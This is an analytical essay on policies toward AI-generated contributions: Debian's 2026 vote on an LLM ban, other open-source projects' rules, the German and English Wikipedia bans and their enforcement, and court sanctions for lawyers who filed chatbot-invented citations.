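Debian's official count (2026) records 425 votes, from about 41% of those eligible. The ban failed at the second step, where at least 301 of the 401 voters who ranked it above or below "None of the above" had to rank it above, and only 144 did. It would also have failed under a simple majority rule. Jackson's text needed only a simple majority and also fell short.

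"Responsible Use" beat every other option head-to-head, so there was no cycle to resolve. It defeated the ban by 287 to 115 and the version with stricter conditions by 203 to 148, while the other 74 voters ranked those two texts equally. The contest for second place was much closer, with proposal 2 beating proposal 6, which encourages people to avoid AI, by 178 to 173.

In a talk the day after voting closed, *Making Things Happen in Debian*, the former project leader Andreas Tille (2026) called the result a "clear rejection of an LLM ban". The ban did lose, but many of the same voters were willing to discourage AI. Proposal 6 did almost as well against "None of the above" as the winner did, and the climate statement also beat "None of the above" comfortably. Tille had seconded both the climate statement and proposal 2. He also said that the climate argument led to no restrictions, but the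 climate text was only a position statement and contained none.

The rule against submitting AI output also beat "None of the above", by 213 to 192, so it might have passed in a yes-or-no vote. At least 69 voters ranked both that rule and the winning text above "None of the above", since the two received 494 such rankings from 425 voters.

But the figure of 213 probably overstates support for such a rule. "None of the above" would have left Debian with no rule on AI, and "Responsible Use" left existing practice almost unchanged. Voters who wanted to bar AI output should have ranked the ban above both, yet only 139 ranked it above the winner. Many of the rest perhaps ranked "None of the above" low because they wanted to end the argument.

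The two-way totals do not show how many voters ranked each text first, or what the 620 developers who did not vote think. They do show that people can dislike AI without wanting to ban it. Hertzog would make LLMs disappear if that were possible, and would forbid new data centres that do not supply their own renewable power. But Hertzog thought a statement from Debian would have little effect on politicians, while a ban would drive away contributors. Another developer's post, *Programming and GR 2026 002*, calls the present state of the industry disastrous but argues that nothing in the technology makes the harms permanent, so a rule that is hard to reverse would be a mistake.

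### Unclear licences

Debian rejects human-written code if its licence is unclear, and Geiger argued that AI output should get no exception. The standard is reasonable, and both of Gentoo's copyright worries are real. The US Copyright Office does not consider someone the author of a machine's output merely because they asked for it. Models can also reproduce existing code, as they can passages from books. Whether the training was lawful is a separate question.

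Supporters of the winning text reply that a ban would barely reduce the risk. Mahinovs argues that, to be consistent, Debian would have to go back to pre-AI versions of the Linux kernel and other programs and reject security fixes for flaws that AI found. Russ Allbery similarly argued in 2024 that if AI output infringes copyright, Debian will face the problem in upstream programs anyway, so it should deal with infringing code as people report it.

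Licensing is a weak reason for Debian to ban AI from packaging while accepting AI-assisted code from upstream. Debian distributes both, so its legal exposure depends on the total, and packaging files are mostly short and formulaic, which makes them much less likely than a large upstream program to copy anything protected. A project can still reasonably hold its own members to a stricter rule than it can impose on others.

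It is a better reason to set conditions, though the conditions are hard to meet. Help Net Security notes that a model's output doesn't show when it has reproduced restrictively licensed code. A contributor told to submit only what she can justify may honestly but wrongly believe she has complied. She can read the tool's terms, as proposal 2 would have asked, and some coding assistants can block suggestions that match public code. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it.

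### The load on reviewers

The argument about reviewers is that AI tools shift work onto them. Writing a plausible change to a program used to take hours, and reading it took less time. With an AI tool, the contributor may spend a minute on a change that takes the reviewer an hour. Gard Spreemann, who proposed the rule against AI output, argued that this imbalance would erode the trust and respect between volunteers. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, describes the same problem in Rust, a programming language whose contributors adopted rules on LLMs in 2026. Reviewers used to take polished work as a sign that its author had made an effort and understood it, but they no longer can.

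*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing the Technical Debt and Maintenance Burden* (Feiyang Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how open-source projects changed after GitHub Copilot arrived. Total output rose, mainly because less experienced developers produced more. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The early Copilot mostly completed code as people typed, so the figures may not hold for today's agents, which write whole changes. The findings still support the complaint that newcomers can gain at the expense of a project's most experienced members.

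The quality of individual changes seems to be a smaller problem. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests, or proposed changes, made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar changes made by people. More than half of the accepted changes needed no revision. The sample includes only requests whose descriptions named the tool, so it leaves out people who hid their use and probably overrepresents careful ones. Help Net Security also cites an analysis of more than 300 code repositories by OX Security, which sells security software. The company found AI-written code no worse line for line than human code, but said that the volume was overwhelming the steps that used to catch mistakes.

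If a project's problem is the volume of contributions, it can limit them directly. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) lists projects that cap the number of open requests per person, require approval before someone can contribute, or close requests automatically. A few have stopped taking outside contributions. These measures work without anyone deciding whether a machine wrote the code, but they obstruct honest newcomers.

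A ban saves reviewers time only if people obey it or if reviewers can reject suspected AI work without explaining what is wrong with it. A reader commenting under Brockmeier's article suggests that a ban might even take up more of reviewers' time, because they would still have to identify the AI work and then face questions from the submitter.

The burden on reviewers also depends on who uses the tool. In Debian, individual maintainers traditionally look after their own packages, so an experienced maintainer who uses AI to update her own package creates no extra work for a reviewer. A stranger who submits a generated package that she does not understand gives someone else hours of work. Concern about reviewers' workload therefore supports a rule for outsiders alone better than a general ban. Meilisearch, a search engine project, has such a rule and refuses AI content in external contributions.

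### Newcomers who do not learn

Geiger worries that newcomers who depend on an LLM never learn the work. This concern would apply even if every package they submitted were perfect, because nobody would learn from correcting mistakes.

Hertzog expects the opposite, that LLMs will help some of the next generation to learn computing and even Debian packaging, and that refusing them will make recruitment harder. Some members would probably have stopped contributing under a ban, and Hertzog expected others to leave if Debian accepted AI. Neither side offered figures. Research on students, whose teachers face a similar choice, can test whether the tools impair learning, but it cannot predict how many volunteers Debian would gain or lose.

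People applying to become Debian developers already have to show an experienced member that they have the necessary skills. Sam Hartman, who has assessed applicants, said in the 2024 discussion that anyone who could not catch an LLM's errors about the material would fail that test without any new policy. Contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, similarly may not submit any change they cannot explain without the help of AI. Such tests also catch people who copied code from Stack Overflow without understanding it, which a ban on AI would not.

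A ban could also exclude useful contributors. Tille uses LLMs to communicate in a foreign language and to keep emotions under control. He always writes the first draft himself and checks the result. Jackson's proposal would have forbidden this in messages to other people unless moderators allowed an exception. Other members would rather read imperfect English than polished machine text, as one said in 2024, because they can ask a person what she meant.

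joey (2026), in *Debian and the sirens*, raises a different worry about skill. This former developer created debhelper, which reduced long, repetitive packaging files to a few lines. Had LLMs existed thirty years ago, joey might simply have generated the long files. Programmers often simplify a system because they are tired of its complexity, and an AI tool that handles the complexity removes the incentive. Debian could then keep procedures that nobody would tolerate doing by hand, and come to depend on proprietary AI to carry them out. The conditions in the winning text do not prevent this, since every generated file could be correct and its author could understand it perfectly.

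### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Allbery objected to Gentoo's rule in 2024 because nobody could enforce it, as Gentoo's supporters admitted. Debian's fourth proposal called a ban both unenforceable and counterproductive. A volunteer can generate code with AI, tidy it and submit it under her own name, and a reviewer usually can't tell.

Geiger's proposal describes the ban as a statement of intent that the community would follow in good faith. In a comment on *Gentoo bans AI-created contributions*, lkundrak (2024) compared generated code with code stolen without AI. Reviewers usually cannot detect that either, and the project trusts contributors not to steal code. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that the point of such policies is to shape social norms. Vaz had made a similar case by comparing an AI policy with Debian's code of conduct, which states things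 that seem obvious to some members and not to others.

Unenforceability is therefore not a decisive objection to a ban. It also counts against the alternatives, because no one can see whether a contributor reviewed her AI output, as the winning text expects, or disclosed all of it, as proposal 2 would have asked.

But a failure to review tends to cause visible errors, and the contributor may be unable to answer questions. Secret but careful use leaves no such signs. Someone who worries only about errors has little reason to mind that, but someone who objects to how companies trained the models will think secret use is wrong even if nobody finds out, and for that person the lack of enforcement is a loss.

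Mahinovs argues that if maintainers may reject any work made with AI, contributors will stop disclosing it, because disclosure could get useful security fixes refused. But without disclosure, a maintainer who does not want AI-assisted work cannot avoid it. Proposals 3 and 6 would have expressly allowed maintainers to refuse such work. The winning text does not settle whether they may, and Hertzog asked for a further statement that each team may decide for its own packages. Such a statement would protect maintainers who object on principle without binding those who don't, provided that contributors were honest about using AI.

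### Whether AI is just another tool

In the 2024 debate, Ansgar Burchardt called generative AI "just another tool". Debian does not ban Tor, software for browsing anonymously, although people can use it to break the law, and it does not ban people for producing poor work. ClickHouse, a database project, compares AI with a keyboard and does not require contributors to mention using it.

The comparison between LLMs and older programming tools holds for responsibility, since people who submit bad code can't blame their editor or their AI for it. It is weaker for the work left to reviewers. *Programming and GR 2026 002* places LLMs in a series that began with numerical machine instructions and continued with languages closer and closer to ordinary speech, each of which some people expected to make programmers unnecessary. But a compiler follows fixed rules when it translates source code into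 machine instructions, so reviewers can read the source code and ignore the translation. An LLM may produce different code each time it gets the same request, so reviewers have to read the code it produces.

The tool argument also leaves out how companies made the tool. In 2024 Charles Plessy called commercial AI systems "copyright laundering machines", but would have accepted one trained with the consent of copyright holders. Librecast compares using an LLM to buying an ivory pendant. The rhinoceros is already dead, but the buyer funds the trade and shows others that she approves of it. Jonathan Chan makes a similar argument about usage figures and influence on colleagues.

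Neither project always treats its tools as neutral. In January 2025 Debian's publicity team stopped posting on X because, in Tille's summary, the platform no longer matched Debian's values. Gentoo is leaving GitHub over an AI product. A project can refuse a supplier for its own official work more easily than it can dictate what members run on their own computers, and Debian has traditionally left that choice to its members. An organisation that objects to AI companies' conduct could likewise refuse to buy or depend on their services while leaving volunteers free to choose.

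### How other projects have decided

Hora and Robbes surveyed 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub in 2026 and found that 118 had an AI policy. Of those, 60 welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 permitted them and 26 discouraged them. Sixty of the policies required disclosure, and 88 required a person to review the work and take responsibility for it.

Outright bans are probably rarer than the figure of 26 suggests. It includes both Copyparty, a file-sharing program whose rules tell contributors not to use AI when writing code, and Mastodon, a social network whose developers only say they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. The count of disclosure rules includes Electron, which encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. Among popular projects with a policy, those that accept AI outnumber the others by more than three to one. The researchers found no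 policy for the other 882 projects, which leaves their reviewers to judge each contribution, as Debian's do.

RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, an industry analyst's survey of 86 organisations, found 72 with formal policies, most of which permit AI. It attributed these policies more to concerns about quality and the burden on reviewers than to copyright. Bans began mainly in operating systems and other low-level software, then spread to desktop programs and game engines. In November 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue to which anyone can suggest projects, listed 22 projects with bans, including the operating system Redox and the browser engine Servo.

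In July 2026, however, the members of Codeberg, the association that runs Gentoo's new host, voted by 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which are built by giving instructions to an AI and hardly checking the code. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) report in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that about half of the active members voted, a somewhat higher share than in Debian. The proposal was also easier to support because it covered only projects with little human checking.

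SourceHut, another code host, announced its own restrictions in August. DeVault (2026), in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, gives politics and ethics as the main reasons, and adds that vibe-coded projects tend to use a great deal of computing and that their owners often abandon them. The staff decided after a discussion in which most participating users supported restrictions.

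By contrast, Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that in November Libreboot, a project that makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban on AI-generated code with a policy of reducing it and allowing exceptions when necessary. The new policy is close to the cautious text that came within five votes of second place in Debian.

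## Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles

Nobody can test an encyclopedia article by running it, as programmers can with code, and on Wikipedia most changes go live before a second person has read them. Its volunteers depend on a rule that readers must be able to check every claim in a published source. AI text often breaks that rule in a way that takes hours to discover. In early 2026 the editors of the German and English editions, which make their own rules, both decided to ban AI text.

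### Claims that a reader can check

According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, the verifiability rule requires everything in an article to be attributable to a reliable published source, and quotations and disputed claims need a citation beside them. A companion rule against original research bars any conclusion that no source states, including one that an editor has pieced together from several sources. Even true claims need a source, so an editor whose grandfather saw a ship sink in fog may not mention the fog until a reliable source has reported it.

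A language model produces likely sentences, so what it writes about one shipwreck may be a sensible guess about shipwrecks in general. Suppose a chatbot writes that a ship sank in fog in 1871 with forty people aboard, and cites a real history of the port. The book's page on the wreck gives the year but mentions neither the fog nor the forty people. A quick search exposes a book that does not exist, as it exposes many of the invented cases that lawyers have cited in court. But someone has to find this book and read the page to discover that it does not support those details. Even that does not show that the sentence is false, because another source might support it.

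AI text also tends to break Wikipedia's neutrality rule. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained of an overly positive or promotional tone. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing attributes this to training on web pages that mostly praise famous people. Specific facts are rare in those pages and praise is common, so a model may call the inventor of the first train-coupling device "a revolutionary titan of industry" instead of naming the invention, which leaves readers nothing to check.

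### How AI-written articles fared against their sources

The best evidence on how often citations fail in this way is in Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026). Wiki Education is a non-profit that teaches newcomers to edit and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its staff ran the 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 comparing the flagged articles with the sources they cited.

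The staff expected invented references, but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles, or about a dozen. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. The staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the newcomers had spent writing them.

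Wiki Education did not report the same check on unflagged articles, and human beginners also cite carelessly, so the figures do not show exactly how much worse the AI text was. But few people who have read their sources would get nearly every citation wrong. The articles were written with chatbots from 2022 to 2025, and Wiki Education warns that its findings may not hold for later ones. Newer models make fewer factual errors, so a repeat check would probably find fewer failures. But a model can still cite the wrong source for a true fact, and a test that scores only whether answers are true will miss that error.

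### How many new articles AI wrote

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated how much AI text reaches the encyclopedia. They ran 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 through two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. To allow for false positives, they set each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone wrote with AI. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the 1% leaves 4.36%, which Brooks and colleagues treat as a minimum because detectors also miss some AI text.

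The detectors agreed in flagging 45 of the new articles. They had never wrongly flagged the same old article, so most of the 45 are probably AI-written. Brooks and colleagues read them all and looked at who had created them. Eight advertised something, such as a winery or a house for sale. Another eight pushed a political viewpoint. One user changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", then an hour later created an AI-written article about it. Others were well organised and well sourced, and their creators seemed to know a niche subject such as fungi or snake breeds.

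Flagged articles had fewer footnotes, averaging about 0.67 per sentence against 0.97 for all new English articles. The estimate of the flagged share is more than two years old, and it has probably grown since. Among Wiki Education's newcomers, the share rose every term after ChatGPT's release.

### How the language editions decided

German Wikipedia editors voted 208 to 108 for a ban, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the new policy forbids posting text that an LLM has written or edited, in articles and on discussion pages, and that administrators can permanently block repeat offenders. The policy allows AI for spelling and grammar, for research that an editor then evaluates, and for fully checked translations from other Wikipedia editions.

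Some opponents said that such a far-reaching change needed a two-thirds majority. That would have required 211 of the 316 votes cast, three more than the ban received. Others objected that the ban rules out citing outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. As heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* points out, many reputable scientific journals now let authors use LLMs if they disclose it.

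English Wikipedia's editors moved more gradually. A proposed policy on large language models (LLMs) would have let people add AI text if they checked it by hand and disclosed the model, much like some of the proposals on Debian's ballot, but it never won enough support. A guideline of November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, told editors not to use LLMs to create new articles from scratch, but did not cover AI paragraphs in existing articles. By then, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, a growing share of reports to administrators were complaints about LLMs, and editors felt overwhelmed.

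The English edition adopted its ban on 20 March 2026. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the count as 40 to 2, other reports give 44 to 2, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions more than 40 editors. The difference matters little because English Wikipedia settles such questions by judging whether a discussion has reached consensus, and this one clearly had. But far fewer people took part than in the German vote, even though the English edition is much larger. The result is weak evidence of the views of editors who use AI and never saw the discussion.

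Policies differ between editions. According to Dataconomy, Spanish Wikipedia bans LLMs even for polishing one's own text or translating. Korean editors took up an AI tool called WikiVault, the subject of *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the sites, wants AI to help editors do research, detect errors and deal with vandalism. In June 2025, it suspended a trial of AI-written article summaries after a backlash from editors.

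### What English Wikipedia forbids and allows

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with exceptions for copyediting and translation. The table combines this guideline with the more detailed advice on the information page.

| Use of an LLM | English Wikipedia's position |
|---|---|
| Writing a new article or new passages | Forbidden, and editors should not paste raw output into drafts either |
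| Rewriting existing passages | Forbidden |
| Basic copyediting of one's own text | Allowed if a person reviews each change and the LLM adds no content |
| Translating an article from another edition | Allowed under conditions |
| Suggesting an outline, finding repetition or criticising a draft | Allowed, but the editor must check the advice |
| Writing comments in discussions | Discouraged, except to correct or translate the editor's own words |

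Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires translators to know both languages well, remove anything the tool invented, and check that the sources cited in the original article support the translated text. Editors had reason to insist on this, since 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that some contributors paid to translate with AI had produced articles with swapped sources and paragraphs based on unrelated material.

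Copyediting is harder to define. The first version of the guideline allowed LLMs to suggest "refinements" to an editor's own writing. By April, the wording was "basic copyedits" and its list of LLMs included the writing assistant Grammarly, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, a news roundup in Wikipedia's community newspaper (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). The information page counts fixing punctuation or splitting an overlong sentence as basic, and fundamental rephrasing as rewriting. An editor who has a chatbot polish a whole paragraph of her own prose therefore breaks the rule even if every fact stays the same. The rule is this strict because a model can change what a sentence means while improving its style, so that the cited source no longer supports it.

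English Wikipedia's rule applies to the text that editors add. They may still use a chatbot for research if they read the sources and write the text themselves, as Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models advises. Wiki Education encourages students to use AI to look for sources and gaps in articles. In seven of its classes, students filled in an anonymous form whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia work, and they described it as helpful in 87% of the 102 responses. No student reported using it to draft text, though they knew that they were not supposed to.

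The guideline's only stated reason for the ban is that LLM text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies of verifiability, no original research and neutrality. It doesn't mention pirated training books or electricity. The information page discusses copyright, but mainly as a problem with the output, such as passages that a model has copied or paraphrased too closely. People who refuse AI because of how companies trained it can cite Wikipedia as an example of a ban, but not one made for their reason.

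Some editors had other motives. The administrator Chaotic Enby, who opened the English discussion, called the policy a "pushback" against companies that force AI on people. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care about people writing the content. In Germany, supporters of the ban hoped that Wikipedia could stand out as a human-written project. If a model never made mistakes, the guideline's stated reason would no longer apply, but these other motives would remain.

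### The argument from scale

Wikipedia already required everything in an article to be verifiable, so a badly sourced AI article broke the rules before the ban. The information page admits that the ban is partly redundant. The case for having it anyway is an argument from scale:

1. A chatbot writes an article in seconds, while checking it against its sources takes hours.
2. If the person who adds the text does not check it, other volunteers have to.
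3. They cannot tell a checked article from an unchecked one without doing the checking themselves.
4. Most people who add AI text do not check it properly.
5. So a rule that merely requires checking leaves volunteers with more work than they can do.

The first step is hard to dispute, and Wiki Education's experience supports the second and third. Most of the edits its staff had to undo looked acceptable on a quick reading, and they found the faults only when they opened the sources.

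The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Suppose that volunteers receive 100 AI-written articles, that each takes two hours to check, and that a third are sound, which is roughly the best that Wiki Education's figures allow. The volunteers would spend 200 hours to get 33 good articles, or about six hours for each, and many of them could write a short article from scratch in that time. If 90 of the articles were sound, each good one would take a little over two hours, and checking might be worthwhile. The argument doesn't require AI text to always be bad, and it therefore weakens as users become more careful or as models keep closer to their sources.

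Wiki Education's figures may also overstate how careless users are, because the figures cover newcomers, many of them students completing an assignment. Longtime editors probably check more. But Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and chatbots give newcomers the most help in producing something that looks like an article.

AI agents have made the imbalance worse, and a duty to review is of little use if no person is there to carry it out. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the English rule, told Adair that an agent can run day and night and do far more damage than a person using an LLM.

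A ban reduces editors' work because, once they are reasonably sure that an LLM wrote a passage, they may remove it without identifying a particular false or unsupported sentence. Anyone who wants to keep the passage must show that it meets the policies. This saves time only when the origin of the text is clear, and according to a note on the information page, very often it isn't.

### The careful editor

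English Wikipedia does not allow volunteers to have a chatbot condense their sources into a draft, even if they would check every sentence. They may ask it to find sources, explain a difficult passage or point out what their own draft has missed, but these uses save much less time than they hoped to save with a generated draft.

Her complaint resembles one from German opponents, who argued that the quality of the result should matter, not how the editor reached it. *LLMs in Wikipedia* describes editors like her, who saw themselves as gatekeepers and said they verified what the models wrote and rewrote it heavily. Such editors may have produced some of the well-sourced articles that Brooks and colleagues found. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* describes earlier research in which experienced editors could use their knowledge of Wikipedia's norms to judge AI text, while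 newcomers had to make the same judgments before they had learned how.

Wiki Education answers that checking AI-written articles takes longer than researching and writing them. That is true for staff who have to track down someone else's sources, but less so for an editor who already has her sources open. A better answer is that if the rule had an exception for careful people, editors would have to judge their own carefulness. According to the information page, people who spot-check a useful-looking answer and find no problem tend to accept the rest. Many of the newcomers whose citations failed probably thought they had been careful enough.

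Wikipedia could exempt only editors who have shown that they can use AI carefully. It has required approval for automated editing programs since 2002, and it could require similar approval for AI-assisted drafting. Volunteers would have to review applicants and watch for misuse, which would take up some of the time the ban saves. Debian could similarly address its concern about strangers who submit work they do not understand by setting stricter rules for people without a track record.

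Without such an exemption, the ban deprives careful editors of some useful help. That loss seems acceptable while there are few careful users and the help would save them only part of an hour. It will become harder to justify if models become able to summarise a set of sources faithfully.

### Faster deletion

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported in August 2025 that English Wikipedia editors had created a shortcut because people could generate bogus articles faster than the community could remove them. An administrator may now immediately delete an article that shows signs that nobody reviewed it, such as text a chatbot addressed to its user, like a remark about being a language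 model, or a plainly wrong citation, like a reference to a work that does not exist. Few AI articles contain such signs, so editors handle most of them in other ways.

Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a series of changes by someone who has repeatedly added AI text, without reviewing each change. They may also propose deleting articles to which nobody else has contributed much. An administrator then checks the case and deletes the article if no one objects within five days. The person must have been blocked for AI use, have become inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, other editors must agree that removal is appropriate. The removed text must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated.

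Anyone can restore the text by taking responsibility for it, checking every source and reworking what fails. This fits a rule about quality, because checking the text would not answer an objection to its origin. The weak point is the test for inactivity, which is no more than five edits to articles in the previous 30 days. A volunteer who took a month off could lose an article she wrote herself, but only if it matched the pattern of other suspect edits, and she could have it restored.

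Wikipedia also tries to stop AI text before editors publish it. Since September 2026, its English editing page has warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other editions received the same warning in October. In autumn 2025, Wiki Education used Pangram to check its new editors' work almost in real time and emailed the people whose edits it flagged. Only 5% of the 6,357 new editors added flagged text to live articles, compared with the 25% its staff had expected from the earlier trend. The 25% is an extrapolation, and some people may have learned to disguise AI text, but the result still suggests that many newcomers stop when someone explains the problem to them.

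### The limits of detection

Detection software is much less accurate on the kind of text that experienced editors produce with AI. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used detectors on English text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model was simply told to write a Wikipedia article on a topic, every detector was right more than 93% of the time. When it did a specific editing task, such as continuing a paragraph from retrieved sources or making a biased sentence neutral, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

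Detectors that Quaremba and colleagues trained on the editing tasks did better. They averaged between 80% and 92% on most of the tasks but only about 65% on single rewritten sentences. Training on generic AI articles did not help much with the realistic tasks, partly because the detectors learned to rely on superficial clues such as heading formatting.

Wiki Education, by contrast, has high confidence in Pangram. Researchers working with the organization ran the program on student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release, and it correctly classed all of them as human. Pangram did wrongly flag some bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education received the service free, and Quaremba and colleagues did not test it. The findings are compatible, though, because a newcomer who pastes in a whole chatbot draft is easier to catch than an experienced editor who gives a model her sources and a narrow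 task.

People also misjudge whether text is AI-written. The advice page on signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study in which heavy users of LLMs correctly judged whether AI had written an article about 90% of the time. It concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. That is right only if about half of the pages the expert reads are AI-written. If 5% are, roughly the share that Brooks and colleagues estimated, then among 1,000 pages the expert would correctly tag 45 of the 50 AI-written ones and wrongly tag 95 of the 950 written by people. About two-thirds of the tags would be wrong. Editors mostly examine pages that already look suspicious, so their tags are more reliable than that. Still, even a good detector, human or software, can be wrong often enough that it should not decide a case alone.

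A careful editor who ignores the ban will therefore usually go unnoticed, as she would in Gentoo, and this gives her a small, unfair advantage over an honest editor who obeys it.

### False accusations

The rules are meant to protect people whose own writing resembles a chatbot's. Under the English guideline, administrators need more than stylistic signs to punish anyone, and are advised to consider whether the text complies with the core policies and what the editor's recent work looks like. The German policy allows blocks only on very clear evidence, and not in cases of doubt. Bluerasberry and colleagues list protection from unfair accusations among the aims of the English change.

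This protection is incomplete, because even an editor who is not sanctioned may have to defend her work in public for days. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and having complaints about it dismissed. The post also links to a discussion of an article about a cave sacred to the Modoc people of California, whose author had to deny four times that AI was used. It mentions credible reports that several German editors had left after similar accusations. The post gives only one side, so it cannot show how common such cases are. Critics of the German ban had predicted endless disputes of this kind because the policy included no reliable way to settle them.

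Wiki Education found a way to avoid some of those disputes. When students insisted that they had written a flagged passage themselves, its staff asked the instructor to check that each fact appeared in the source cited for it. If they all did, the text went back into the article, whoever had written it. Many instructors who tried this found that the sources did not contain the facts.

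## Lawyers, courts and invented citations

A lawyer signs what she files in court, and a judge who finds a false citation in it can fine her, report her to the body that licenses her, or throw out her client's case. Wikipedia's volunteers, by contrast, can delete a careless newcomer's article but have little other power over its author. Since 2023, courts and lawyers' associations have mostly relied on lawyers' responsibility for their filings instead of banning generative AI, but invented citations have kept appearing in court.

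### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, and Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

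In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they misled the court after the problem was discovered. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, and compared it with help from junior lawyers and legal databases.

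Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added the opinion, with working links to the cases it cited, some of which were also fake. Both companies removed it within days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a case disciplining another lawyer.

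### What the database records

Charlotin started his database in 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. It contained 712 decisions at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, but he also includes some in which a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. Many entries record only a warning.

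Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed British incidents. It classes 64 as involving people representing themselves, 18 as involving lawyers or their staff, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

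Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers, or about a fifth, and an order to pay money in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

Some judges have gone much further. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a lawyer's case and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations. Several courts have written that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had owned up at once.

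### Existing duties instead of a ban

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest American lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adapted into their own. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512. The Lawyer Magazine's *American Bar Association releases first ethics guidance on AI use by lawyers* reports that the committee confirmed those rules already cover generative AI. National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists the duties the committee applied: competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, bringing only claims that have merit, honesty towards the court, supervision of others, and reasonable fees.

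Suppose a lawyer wants a chatbot to summarise a client's medical records. Her duty of competence requires her to understand roughly what the tool can do and where it goes wrong. Her duty of confidentiality requires her to get the client's informed consent if the developer may train on what she types in. If she charges by the hour and the summary takes one hour instead of five, she may bill for only one. How much of the summary she has to check depends on the tool and the task, so the opinion is an example of context-specific assessment.

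None of these duties concerns how a developer made the tool, so a lawyer who objects to training on pirated books has to base her objection on something else. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, notes the committee's speculation that lawyers may one day have to use generative AI to do their work competently. A lawyer who refuses it on principle might then be failing her clients, whereas Chan or a volunteer editor who refuses it gives up only her own convenience.

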